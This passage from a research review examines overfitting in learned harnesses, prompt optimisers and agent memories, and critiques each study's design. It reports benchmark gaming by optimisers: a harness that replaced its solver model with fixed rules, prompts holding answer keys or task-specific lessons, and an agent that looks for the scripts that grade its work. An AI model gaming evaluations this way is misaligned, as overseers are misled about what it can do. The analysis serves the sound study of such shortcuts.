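In the most extreme case of overfitting, Claude Opus 4.8 expanded the ALFWorld harness from 66 to 503 lines of code, which chose every action by fixed rules. The expanded harness completed every search task without calling its solver model. That model, which has 0.8 billion weights, had completed none of these tasks with the starting harness.

All of the gain counts as overfitting, almost by definition, because the shortcut was the whole controller and disabling it left nothing that could complete a task.

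The controller also did well on tasks that looked new. The 50 search games covered three types of chore: moving an object, cleaning it first or heating it first. Of the 120 test games, 75 involved other types, such as cooling an object or examining it under a lamp, and another 20 took place in bedrooms, which did not appear in the search games. The controller completed 112 of the 120 test games (93.3%), including at least 87 of the 95 with a new chore or room.

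This apparently excellent generalisation can't be evidence about the solver model, which the harness never used. It also doesn't show that the controller could plan for new kinds of chore, because the code already contained a rule for cooling objects in the fridge. No search game required cooling, so the rule's presence fits Ding and colleagues' view that the proposing model probably already knew the benchmark.

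The search may also have helped. The proposing model had access to the average score on a validation set that included all six types of chore, but not to the individual games. A rise in that average could still confirm that a rule for an unseen chore worked.

A planner should be able to work out steps for an unfamiliar goal. This controller matched fixed phrases and object names, so rewording the task or renaming an object might make it fail. Ding and colleagues expect this but did not test it.

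SkillOpt wrote similar recipes and likely locations into a text skill for a 4-billion-parameter solver model. Overfitting accounted for an estimated 44% of the skill's gain, compared with 93% for Meta-Harness with the same solver model. The share may be lower because the skill contained more useful advice. Benchmark knowledge may also be harder to remove completely from prose than from a table in code, in which case 44% is too low.

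### The LiveMath option

The LiveMath shortcut came from an attempt to prevent a different one. He, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark, which later studies call LiveMath, in *LiveMathematicianBench*. To stop models from simply checking each option against the question, they replaced the correct option in some questions with a statement that another option was true but a stronger result could be proved. The model would have to find the true option and then work out whether it could be strengthened.

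This made the questions much harder for models that had not learned to choose the new option. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 67.4% of the ordinary questions right but only 17.6% of the altered ones, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. But the new option always replaced the correct one, so it was right whenever it appeared.

The published accuracies imply that 85 of the 177 questions have this option. A program that chose it whenever it appeared, and guessed on the other questions, would score about 58% on average without doing any mathematics. The best model that He and colleagues tested scored 43.5%.

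Researchers disagree about whether a rule favouring the stronger-result option is a shortcut. In SkillOpt's LiveMath run with GPT-5.5, one accepted edit produced a skill with the instruction to rank options by the strength of their claims and prefer a justified stronger-result option. Accuracy was 66.9% with the skill and 37.6% without it. Yang and colleagues call the rule procedural because it names no particular question. With a smaller solver model, Ding and colleagues found that SkillOpt produced a blunter rule that made the stronger-result option the default. They attributed 88% of the gain from this rule to overfitting.

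Both descriptions are reasonable, since comparing the strength of claims is real mathematical work and the GPT-5.5 rule calls for a justification. Yang and colleagues also found that LiveMath skills helped smaller models and worked in other harnesses. But those tests used the same benchmark, so the option was still right every time. A better test would add the option to questions where it is wrong. A skill that teaches comparison should still help there, while one that favours the option automatically should lower the score.

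### What remained on SWE-bench

The SWE-bench results look most like real improvements. In one Meta-Harness run, a small Qwen model solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks. Based on the published shares, overfitting accounts for three of those 13 and extra computation for another three, leaving seven.

The overfitting came from a warning against large repairs, triggered by adding at least 12 lines or deleting at least eight. These limits were based on earlier attempts at the search tasks. Most repairs in the benchmark are small, but a real bug may need a larger one. Much of the remaining gain came from notifying the model when a command had failed to change any file, which should help with almost any coding task.

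A larger Qwen model solved 16 more search tasks, and the remainder accounted for 15 of them. Its new harness detected a general failure in reading the model's commands and contained nothing specific to the benchmark. It removed an obstacle to abilities the model already had, as did the harness in Xu's experiments that shortened long outputs.

Both of these harnesses also raised scores on held-out tasks. Two others did not, even though the method had assigned their whole gain to the remainder. Their gains during search were only four and six tasks out of 48, so lucky selection is a plausible explanation. A large remainder is therefore a reason to test a harness on new tasks, but not a substitute for testing it.

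Ding and colleagues also tried choosing Meta-Harness's final harness by its score on a separate validation set. Average held-out performance rose by 8.5 points on SWE-bench but only 0.8 on LiveMath. This would make sense if the SWE-bench harnesses had partly overfitted to the tasks used in the search. On LiveMath, the shortcut also worked on the validation questions.

### Learned harnesses against plain repetition

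Wang and colleagues compared whole methods instead of dividing up a gain. Each method had a budget of five attempts at every Terminal-Bench task:

- Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts with a fixed harness.
- Sequential refinement also keeps the harness fixed, but gives the model a summary of its previous attempt.
- Harness evolution uses AHE to revise one harness for all the tasks.
- Harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task.

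These are the average results for three solver models. With no tests available, the score is for the final answer. With tests, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes:

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
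| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

When tests were available, harness evolution gained more than 11 points over a single attempt, while five attempts with an unchanged harness gained over 14. The two methods differ by less than three tasks out of 89, so the results do not establish that evolution is worse, but they show that its apparent gain can be explained without learning.

Besides solving the tasks used in the search, a learned harness could help with new tasks without further search. In Wang and colleagues' held-out test, however, the average gain was zero. Doubling the search budget for Claude Opus 4.6 produced a score 0.3 points below the starting harness's, though the test had only 34 tasks and could have missed a modest benefit.

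Revision may have added so little in harness scaling because many of the edits recorded a fix for one task, such as which version of a program to install or how to count the tokens in a particular dataset. Wang and colleagues judged that most of these fixes saved time on tasks the agent could already solve, and that it still could not solve a core of hard tasks.

Long games gave better results. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the rules by playing, revising the whole harness during each game raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra could not read small symbols reliably. When it could revise only its notes, it was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote a program to compare the symbols and finished the game in 256 actions.

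Both systems had a limit of 2,000 game actions, but this did not limit how much the model could reason or run its tools between actions, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. Wang and colleagues matched the systems more strictly on five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, giving each system 12 hours, including any time spent revising the harness. The average gains there were smaller, at 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4. In both sets of games, the agent learned from the same game it was scored on, so the results show adaptation to that game but do not test transfer to other games.

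## How optimised prompts perform on shifted tasks

When an agent revises its harness during a game, the changes only need to work for that game. People usually keep an optimised prompt for longer, and may later use it on problems unlike those it was optimised on or with a newer solver model. A prompt can handle one of these shifts and fail on the other, and some studies have mixed the two.

### How a prompt fills up with narrow rules

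Prompt optimisers learn from particular mistakes. In the object-counting example, the advice to list every item and the rule about tomatoes might both correct the same wrong total, so the training score does not favour the general advice. After many rounds, the prompt may contain a rule for each unusual item that came up.

Fu and colleagues call this prompt distributional overfitting. The error on training problems falls, while the gap between that error and the error on shifted problems grows. They describe the wasted space in a prompt with this measure:

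inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope)

A rule's scope, from 0 to 1, is its average relevance to problems that keep the same task but vary in wording, size or difficulty. For example, a hypothetical 40-token prompt with one rule of scope 0.9 has an inefficiency of 4. Adding three rules about particular vegetables, each with a scope of 0.05, might lengthen the prompt to 100 tokens. The average scope would then fall to 0.26 and the inefficiency would rise to about 74.

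A program can count tokens, but scope is an average over problems the optimiser has never seen, and someone has to judge whether each rule applies to each problem. Fu and colleagues therefore have a language model guess whether an edit made the prompt broader or narrower, and never calculate scope itself. Even an exact figure would measure relevance, not correctness, so a prompt full of bad advice that applied to every problem would have an inefficiency of zero.

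Their optimiser, TextReg, tries to limit both length and narrowness in three stages:

1. It filters the feedback. A language model sorts each proposed correction into a general rule, a patch for one case or a matter of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also sees how often earlier rounds produced the same rule, since a correction that keeps coming back is more likely to be general.
2. It checks each edit. If the new prompt is more than 20% longer than the last one, or seems narrower, a language model writes advice on what to shorten or generalise.
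3. It rewrites the prompt using both the feedback and this advice. The feedback takes priority if the two conflict.

### Results on larger puzzles

Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on three-object versions of two puzzles, the ordering puzzle described earlier and one that asks where an object ends up after a series of swaps. They compared TextReg with TextGrad, which also rewrites a prompt from a language model's criticism but has no check on length or scope. They repeated each search with four random seeds, using 36 training examples, Qwen2.5-7B as the solver model and GPT-4o to write the edits. They then tested the prompts on five- and seven-object puzzles, 250 of each kind, using four other solver models. The baseline was a fixed prompt that asks the model to think step by step.

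TextGrad's prompts beat the unoptimised prompt on some shifted tasks and did worse on others. On five-object ordering with Phi-3.5, they scored 46.1%, against 57.0% for the unoptimised prompt. On seven-object tracking with Llama-3.1, they scored 66.7%, against 48.5%. Fu and colleagues also tested prompts optimised on GSM8K on two other arithmetic sets, which makes 24 combinations of solver model and test. TextGrad scored below the unoptimised prompt in 14 of these, above it in seven and level with it in three. TextReg scored above it in 21 and below it in two.

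These are the averages over the four solver models on the puzzles:

| Shifted test | Unoptimised prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad with a larger search budget | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, five objects | 55.2% | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Ordering, seven objects | 49.3% | 46.1% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Tracking, five objects | 56.5% | 59.4% | 63.0% | 68.4% |
| Tracking, seven objects | 52.0% | 57.7% | 63.6% | 64.1% |

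A TextReg search makes 174 calls to GPT-4o, while a normal TextGrad search makes 84. When TextGrad had 180 calls and could choose among eight rewrites at each step, it closed about two thirds of the gap to TextReg, so more search explains much of TextReg's lead. More search doesn't always help, though. A third optimiser, REVOLVE, lost four to six points on the tracking puzzles with the same increase in search.

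Prompt length alone does not explain the remaining differences in accuracy. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351, while their accuracy on seven-object puzzles with two of the solver models fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's final prompts had 160 tokens and scored 47.0%. But REVOLVE's were shorter, at 131 tokens, and scored 43.9%, and a version of TextGrad with a simple penalty on length also did worse than TextReg. Narrow rules are the most obvious other explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect because Fu and colleagues did not measure the scope of the finished prompts.

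Choosing a prompt by in-distribution accuracy would have favoured TextGrad, whose prompt did worse than TextReg's on larger puzzles. On new three-object tracking puzzles, TextGrad raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.8%, while TextReg raised it only to 86.0%. With 100 test puzzles, that difference could be due to chance.

### Two shifts at once

The main experiment changed the puzzle and the solver model together, so a low score could mean that the prompt's rules suit only small puzzles or that they suit only Qwen2.5. We also cannot calculate what share of in-distribution performance carries over, because the in-distribution scores come from Qwen2.5 and the shifted scores come from other models.

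Fu and colleagues ran a smaller check to separate the effect of changing the solver model from the effect of larger puzzles. They optimised prompts on three-object tracking with the same model they then used for the seven-object test. With Llama-3, the unoptimised prompt scores 36.5% on that test. TextGrad's prompts scored 38.0% when optimised with Qwen2.5 and 47.6% when optimised with Llama-3. Most of TextGrad's apparent failure on this test therefore came from the change of model, not the larger puzzles. TextReg's lead over TextGrad also shrank from 10.3 points to 3.2 when the model stayed the same.

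With Phi-3.5, the choice of model for the search made little difference, as TextGrad scored 92.8% with one model and 91.6% with the other. The check did not include the ordering puzzles, where TextGrad had done the most harm, so we don't know which shift caused those losses.

### The same task with a new solver model

Agrawal and colleagues changed only the solver model, giving GPT-4.1 Mini the unaltered prompts that GEPA had produced with Qwen3-8B. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts optimised with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The transferred prompts therefore achieved about three quarters of the gain. Half of their gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose by 27.7 points. The starting prompt for HotpotQA was a single line with almost no explanation of the task, so a clear description would probably help any model. On LiveBench-Math the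 gain was 1.1 points.

Prompts transferred less consistently in a study of chess puzzles. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on eight solver models, three times each, with 559 puzzles for training and 559 for testing. Four of the models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. The researchers then took one prompt from each of seven models and tried it on the other seven. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

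How much a prompt helped its own model poorly predicted how much it would help others. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from optimisation, rising from 26.3% to 33.9% accuracy with the best optimiser, but its prompt lowered accuracy on five of the other seven models. Jev 1.13 is a much weaker model that chooses among legal moves instead of writing text. Its prompt raised accuracy on all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro did better with Jev's prompt (17.6%) than with any prompt optimised on DeepSeek itself (16.3% at best).

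For each model, Lesort and colleagues picked the prompt that scored highest in a single run on the test puzzles, then measured transfer on the same puzzles. This weakens the result because it inflates each prompt's gain on its own model, and it may also inflate the transfer if a prompt happened to suit those puzzles regardless of the model. The count of 31 against 16 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only seven prompts produced all 49 pairings.

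Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used a simplified version of GEPA, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the solver model, to optimise prompts for formal algebra proofs and for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then gave the prompts to three other models, and concluded that the gains came from habits of reasoning specific to one model. The published percentages imply 36 problems per benchmark, which gives these numbers of correct answers:

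| Solver model | Algebra: starting prompt | Algebra: optimised | Algebra: hand-written | GPQA: starting prompt | GPQA: optimised | GPQA: hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33 | 36 | 35 | 32 | 34 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 | 22 | 17 | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| GLM 5 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 32 | 33 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 29 | 29 | 30 |

The hand-written prompt in the table is the more detailed of two that Pandey and colleagues wrote. Their main evidence against transfer is that it beat the optimised prompt three times on the other models, but each time by only one problem. The optimised prompt never solved fewer problems than the starting prompt, and its largest gain was on GPT-5.4-mini, not DeepSeek. The researchers don't describe repeated searches or a separate test set. The differences are too small to show either that the gains transfer or that they are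 specific to one model.

### New tasks with the same solver model

Lesort and colleagues also kept the solver model and changed the task. They had three models play up to ten moves from each of ten starting positions against Stockfish, a strong chess program, with and without the prompts that had helped on puzzles. They scored each move by how much worse it was than Stockfish's choice. With the prompts, this gap shrank slightly on average for all three models, but none of the changes was significant.

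This test could easily have missed a real benefit, so it leaves open whether advice for puzzles helps in play. A few disastrous moves dominate the two weaker models' averages, which ran into the thousands on a scale where a pawn is worth 100. Qwen3.8-27B was checkmated in 14 of 30 games with the plain prompt and nine with the optimised one, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in nine and six respectively. Those differences could also be due to chance.

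Agrawal and colleagues report a generalisation gap for GEPA, the difference between a prompt's final test score and the best validation score in the search. They found a smaller gap for GEPA's instructions than for MIPROv2's prompts, which consist mostly of worked examples, and suggest that newer models are better at following instructions. A small gap is some evidence that a prompt was not selected by luck, a problem that turned gains into losses in some of the runs by Giummarra and colleagues. It is little evidence that the prompt will work on new families of tasks, because on four of the six benchmarks the validation and test problems come from the same source.

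IFBench, the clearest exception, tests whether a model obeys constraints on its answer, such as using a certain word three times. Agrawal and colleagues trained and selected prompts on one set of constraints and tested them on 58 new types. GEPA gained only 1.7 points with Qwen3-8B and 4.9 with GPT-4.1 Mini, against averages of 11 and 14 points on the other five benchmarks. Without a test on new problems with the old constraints, we can't tell whether the gains shrank on the new constraints or were already small on the old ones.

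One variant of GEPA, which merges parts of different candidate prompts, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the new constraints in the IFBench test set from 36.9 to 28.2. The starting prompt was also a candidate, so the merged prompt must have done at least as well on the old constraints to be chosen. The same variant gained 8.2 points with GPT-4.1 Mini, so merging does not always do harm.

GEPA's design encourages narrow content. GEPA always instructs the proposing model to put all "niche and domain specific factual information" into the prompt, because the solver model may not have it later, and to include general strategies too. These instructions make it less surprising that the research agent's prompt in the study by Lumer and colleagues contained an answer key as well as useful rules.

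### Optimising an agent twice

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested what happens when new tasks arrive after an agent has been optimised once. They used GPT-5.5 as the solver model and hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. In the first phase, three optimisers each improved the same starting agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then tested each resulting agent, with no further learning, on those 12 tasks and 10 new ones. In the second phase, each optimiser could learn from all 22.

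GEPA changed only the prompt, which grew from five lines to 103. The additions included lessons that named three training tasks and gave exact file paths and error messages. Meta-Harness changed the agent's code, mainly to detect more reliably when a command had finished. RELAI-VCL could change both the prompt and the code, and it rejected any edit that broke a task the agent could already do.

Wang and colleagues report a "transfer" score for all 22 tasks, which includes the 12 that the optimisers had trained on. With two attempts per task, the published percentages allow us to separate the new tasks:

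| Agent | Successes on training tasks, of 24 | Successes on new tasks, of 20 | Reported transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 15 | 10 | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 54.5% |
| Meta-Harness | 16 | 14 | 68.2% |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 72.7% |

GEPA's agent did worse than the starting agent on new tasks, which is consistent with its prompt being full of narrow lessons, but the difference is three attempts, or about one standard error. RELAI-VCL has the best transfer score only because it led on the training tasks. Meta-Harness did slightly better on the new tasks alone.

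Wang and colleagues, who work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, suggest that rejecting harmful edits also filters out shortcuts. The experiment does not isolate the effect of this rule, because the optimisers differ in many other ways. Before declaring a task finished, RELAI-VCL's agent also looks for the scripts that will check its work. This habit is not specific to any one task, but it may be useful mainly on benchmarks where the agent can access such scripts.

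In the second phase, GEPA rose to 72.7% and RELAI-VCL to 77.3%, while Meta-Harness fell to 59.1%. All 22 tasks were training tasks by then, so these scores show whether an optimiser can keep fitting a growing list of tasks. They don't test transfer to unseen tasks. GEPA's prompt grew to 195 lines and mentioned two more tasks by name.

### Soft prompts in new domains

Most of the evidence on soft prompts in new domains is dated. In *Concentrate Attention*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained soft prompts for RoBERTa-large, a small model from 2019, on two datasets and tested them on a third. On average, accuracy was 6 to 7 points lower on an unseen dataset than on a familiar one, compared with a 3-point drop for prompts written by people.

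Here too, the accuracy drop in that comparison makes soft prompts look more fragile than they are. Product reviews were the only sentiment test where both training sets came from a different domain, film reviews. Three kinds of soft prompt scored 65% to 66% on it, against 53% for the human-written prompts. When trained on product reviews directly, they scored 76% to 78%, against 58%, so the soft prompts kept about two thirds of their gain in the new domain. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, they scored at most 53% on unseen datasets, where guessing would score 50%, so nothing useful seems to have transferred.

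With larger models, learned prefixes can perform poorly even without a shift. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained prefixes on one example per class and averaged five trials. On a set of BIG-bench tasks, LLaMA2-7B-Chat reached 21% with a prefix and 67% with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. The paper attributes the prefix's low score to competition for attention, because a long prefix crowds out the question and a short one has little effect on a long input. Its proposed method moves the learned content out of the attention calculation, and it reports a better balance between familiar and shifted accuracy. However, this method adds a new trained component inside the model, so its success is weak evidence about ordinary soft prompts.

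### Which results meet the standards

A convincing test of transfer needs a baseline without the learned prompt, several independent searches, and test problems that played no part in writing or choosing the prompt. The studies compare as follows:

| Study | What changed | Baseline | Repeated searches | Unused test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Puzzle size and solver model | Yes | Four | Yes |
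| Agrawal and colleagues, Qwen prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini | Solver model | Yes | None reported | Yes |
| Agrawal and colleagues, IFBench | Types of constraint | Yes | None reported | Yes |
| Lesort and colleagues, puzzles | Solver model | Yes | Three, but only the best prompt went on to the transfer test | No |
| Lesort and colleagues, play | Task | Yes | One prompt per model | Yes |
| Pandey and colleagues | Solver model | Yes | None reported | Not described |
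| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | Tasks | Yes | None reported | Only the ten new tasks |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the recent studies, only the one by Fu and colleagues meets all three standards, and only its seven-object tracking test changes the task while keeping the solver model fixed. On these larger puzzles, TextGrad beat the unoptimised prompt by 11 points with Llama-3 and 3 with Phi-3.5, while TextReg beat it by 14 and 4. The puzzles have been public since 2022, so the solver models' training data may have included them. Lesort and colleagues provide scripts that build new puzzle sets from recent games, so others could repeat their transfer test on positions absent from any model's training data.

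## How agent memories perform on shifted tasks

A prompt optimiser usually finishes before anyone uses its prompt, but a memory such as Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps changing during the test. Its most dramatic result, on the Game of 24, is also the hardest to classify. Suzgun and colleagues report these scores on 100 puzzles:

| System | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 10% | 12% |
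| Cheatsheet instructions with an empty memory | 19% | 10% |
| Similar past attempts, pasted in unedited | 6% | 11% |
| Memory rewritten after each puzzle | 93% | 14% |
| Memory rewritten before each puzzle, using similar past attempts | 99% | 14% |

GPT-4o's gain came from its stored program. Claude continued to do the arithmetic by hand, so its memory never gained a program worth reusing.

The program works because the puzzle is small. Four numbers allow 24 orders, 64 choices of operators and five ways to place brackets, so there are at most 7,680 expressions to try. *PEA* (2025) also generates and checks every valid expression, but it uses a fixed procedure instead of a learned memory. It solved all 100 puzzles in an especially hard set with every model tested, while OpenAI's o1, reasoning step by step, solved 60. GPT-4o must have been able to write such a program before its memory contained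 one, and the memory made it use this ability every time.

GPT-4o's memory could have taught it a solver for one puzzle, or a habit of writing code whenever a problem has a limited number of possible answers. To find out, someone could freeze the memory after the 100 puzzles and test it on other problems:

| New problems | If the memory taught a solver | If the memory taught a habit |
|---|---|---|
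| More Game of 24 puzzles | Gain persists | Gain persists |
| Four numbers that must make 36 | Gain persists if the program is easy to adapt | Gain persists |
| A different puzzle that a program can search | No gain | Gain persists |
| Questions where code is no help | No gain | No gain, or a loss if the model writes code anyway |

Testing a version of the memory that keeps the advice to write a program but omits the program itself would show whether the advice is enough.

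Suzgun and colleagues did not run this test, and their other results don't settle the matter. In one task, GPT-4o had to fill in the missing operators in equations such as 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 88% with the cheatsheet instructions and an empty memory, and to about 100% with a memory. The instructions, which recommend code, were therefore nearly enough on their own for this puzzle but not for the Game of 24. Each memory was scored on the same benchmark it came from, so the results don't show whether the habit of using code carried over from one puzzle to the other.

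A model can also learn the wrong rule from a memory of solved puzzles. *MemTrapBench* (2026) tests whether a model given a history of solved Game of 24 puzzles overgeneralises a hidden constraint on the operations.

The empty-memory baseline matters on real mathematics too. On 133 AIME questions from 2020 to 2024, Claude answered 9 correctly without Dynamic Cheatsheet and 54 with it. With the instructions alone and an empty memory, it answered 40 correctly, so the instructions account for 31 of the 45 extra correct answers. With similar past attempts pasted in instead of the curated memory, it answered 52 correctly.

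Extra computation does not easily explain the rest. On the 60 questions from 2024 and 2025, Claude answered 18 correctly with an empty memory, 17 when it voted over three attempts, and 26 with a memory that it rewrote after each question. Voting over three attempts would use about 1,500 tokens per question, and the rewritten memory used about 1,800.

### Scores during learning and after it

A score from a stream of questions mixes answers from many versions of the memory. Dong and colleagues designed SeqMem-Eval to separate what such a score combines. Let A(t, s) be 1 if the agent solves task t with the memory it has at step s, and 0 if it does not. For a stream of T tasks:

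online accuracy = (1/T) × Σ A(t, t)

backward transfer(h) = (1/(T − h)) × Σ [A(t, t + h) − A(t, t)]

forgetting(h) = (1/(T − h)) × Σ [max A(t, s) − A(t, t + h)], with the maximum over s from t to t + h

Hold-out accuracy is the final memory's average score on tasks that never entered the stream. Backward transfer measures how much later updates help with old tasks, and forgetting measures the share of old tasks the agent could once solve but no longer can. Suppose an agent solves six of ten early tasks when it first attempts them, nine at some point during the next 100 updates, and seven after those updates. Its backward transfer is 0.1 (from six to seven) and its forgetting is 0.2 (from nine to seven).

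The forgetting formula can give a positive score when nothing has been forgotten, because it compares the best score on each task with a single later score. A model with a 60% chance of solving each task, whatever its memory contains, would solve 94% of the tasks at least once in three tests but only 60% in the last test. The formula counts the difference as 34 points of forgetting. With two tests, the figure is 24. Dong and colleagues found that forgetting generally grew over longer stretches, but some of that growth could be noise, since their models sampled answers with some randomness. Repeating the same tests without a memory would show how much. Random variation does not bias backward transfer in this way.

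In the backward-transfer results, accuracy on a task often rose by surprisingly little (less than 5 points), and sometimes fell, immediately after an update based on that same task and its feedback. Many of these memories were evidently poor even at storing answers.

Dong and colleagues ran eight memory methods with two solver models. The next table averages the results for Qwen3-8B over five benchmarks: HumanEval (short programming tasks), MATH-500, APIBench (writing a line or two of code to call a suitable software tool), and the engineering and physics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. All figures are gains in points over the same model without a memory:

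| Memory | Online gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| Three most recent tasks, unedited | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Three most similar past tasks, unedited | 2.7 | −2.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 2.1 | −1.6 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 2.7 | −0.9 |
| G-Memory | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| ExpeL, one attempt per task | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| ExpeL, up to three attempts per task | 13.8 | 2.6 |

Every method improved accuracy online, but three reduced it on held-out questions. The held-out sets are small, with 32 to 280 questions each. If a memory changed a fifth of the outcomes, the 95% interval around its average held-out gain would extend about 4 points either way, so none of these gains is clearly different from zero.

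ExpeL shows how gains from extra attempts can be mistaken for gains from memory. When it could retry a task after learning that its answer was wrong, its online gain more than tripled, but its held-out gain hardly changed. Adding the three most recent tasks to the prompt worked about as well on held-out questions as any of the more elaborate memories. Every held-out question gets the same three tasks, so they can contribute little beyond showing how to set out an answer.

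The gap between online and held-out gains is largest on APIBench. G-Memory, which links past tasks and the lessons drawn from them in a graph, raised online accuracy from 64.5% to 80.8%. On 120 held-out requests, it scored 67.5%, compared with 67.8% without a memory. Even with a generous allowance for chance, a true held-out gain as large as the 16 points seen online is implausible.

Learning the answer format cannot explain the online gain, because the held-out requests use the same format and would have benefited too. The memory may have helped with requests that resembled earlier ones in the stream. The held-out requests came from the benchmark's training data, so they may have had fewer close matches in the stream. The memory may also have got worse. A line fitted to G-Memory's held-out scores falls by 6.4 points over the run, and only the final memory counts towards hold-out accuracy.

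### Maths memories on other subjects

Dong and colleagues also took the memories that Qwen3-8B had built on MATH-500 and tested them on the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025 and on MMLU-Pro physics. On AIME, the memories gave small gains over the model alone, though these gains varied by method and by point in the stream. On physics, every method's score stayed below that of the model alone.

The AIME results are too imprecise to show that anything transferred. Each exam has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The physics result is stronger evidence because it was consistent, though Dong and colleagues do not report how many questions that test used.

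The loss in physics may come from the answer format rather than a failure to generalise. The prompts for MATH-500 and AIME require a mathematical answer in a box, while the physics prompt requires the letter of the correct option. A memory full of solved maths problems might lead the model to box a number when the answer should be a letter. Counting the answers that were not letters would test this. If they made up most of the lost answers, a reminder of the format would fix them, and the memories might be harmless in physics, though still not useful.

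### Search plans on new question sets

Other studies report that memories do help on unfamiliar tasks. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a research agent a bank of past cases. Each case records a task, the agent's plan and whether the plan succeeded. GPT-4.1 reads a few retrieved cases and writes a plan, which another language model carries out with web search and other tools.

Memento can retrieve cases by similarity or with a small trained network. The network estimates Q, the probability that a given case will lead to success on the current task, and learns by reducing this loss:

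loss = −r × log Q − (1 − r) × log(1 − Q)

Here r is 1 if the agent succeeded after reading the case and 0 if it failed. Both language models stay fixed.

To test transfer, Zhou and colleagues filled the bank with cases from four sets of factual questions and tested the agent on three others. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 9.6 points. The shift between sets is modest, because all seven contain open-domain questions that the agent can research in much the same way, but the gains can't have come from stored answers to the test questions.

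The agent's score without memory differs between two tables. In the main comparison over all seven sets, where a language model judged the answers, the agent scored 72.2% without memory and 80.4% with it. The largest transfer gain, 9.6 points, equals the difference for one of the unseen sets in this comparison, or 12 more correct answers out of 125. A separate table of repeated runs gives nearly the same first-round score with memory, 80.5%, but 78.7% without it. If both tables use the same measure, memory adds either about 8 points or about 2 over the seven sets, depending on which baseline is right.

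The repeated runs also weaken the claim that the agent improves by accumulating cases. Over five rounds, the agent gained 5.0 points with the trained memory and 5.8 without a memory, so something about repeating the rounds raised both scores.

A single retrieved case brought most of the benefit. The average score was 72.2% with no cases, 77.9% with one and 78.5% with four. A planner may need only one good example, or any example may be enough because it shows what a plan should look like. Giving the agent one random case would separate these explanations. The gain is less likely to come from shorter or tidier answers, because it was larger under the lenient judge than under a score that penalises extra words.

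Prior exposure may also have helped. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the question sets were contaminated, since one model did better on them from its own knowledge than with live search. Most of that difference appeared only in the score that penalises extra words, so some of it may reflect longer answers.

### Training on code and testing on maths

MemGen, whose trained adapters insert short runs of vectors while the model writes, produced a more distant transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained it on KodCode, a set of programming problems, and the accuracy of a solver model with 1.5 billion weights on the MATH benchmark rose from 36.6% to 54.2%. Other results for the same model suggest a different reading:

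| System | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 36.6% |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 45.2% |
| MemGen trained on maths by imitating solutions | 47.1% |
| MemGen trained on maths by reinforcement learning | 53.4% |
| MemGen trained on code by imitating solutions | 54.2% |

A one-line instruction achieved about half of the gain. Training on code also did better than the same kind of training on maths. This is easier to explain if the adapters changed how the model lays out its work or its final answer than if they stored mathematical knowledge, although a difference in test conditions between the two experiments could also be responsible.

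The plain prompt is an even weaker baseline for SmolLM3-3B, another of the solver models. The model's accuracy on MATH was 16.2% with the plain prompt, 56.3% when told to reason step by step, and 57.4% with MemGen trained on maths by imitation. Step-by-step prompting without any memory therefore achieved 40.1 points of MemGen's apparent 41.2-point gain over the plain prompt.

In the opposite direction, training on school arithmetic raised accuracy on GPQA by 6.1 points. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 19.6 points in the same experiment. The largest solver model starts at 89% on GSM8K and can't gain that much, so the result must come from one of the smaller models, which start at 9% and 12% on GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A model that moves from 12% to 18% has probably learned to give a readable answer more often, and there is no sign that it knows more science.

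These results show the adapters did not damage the model's other abilities, whereas ordinary training sometimes did. After training on four datasets in turn, ending with code, the 1.5-billion-weight model scored 20% on GPQA with MemGen and 2.5% when the researchers had trained the model itself. But the gains on new tasks should be measured against a better baseline, ideally the step-by-step prompt with the answer format stated clearly.

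### Choosing memories in a new service domain

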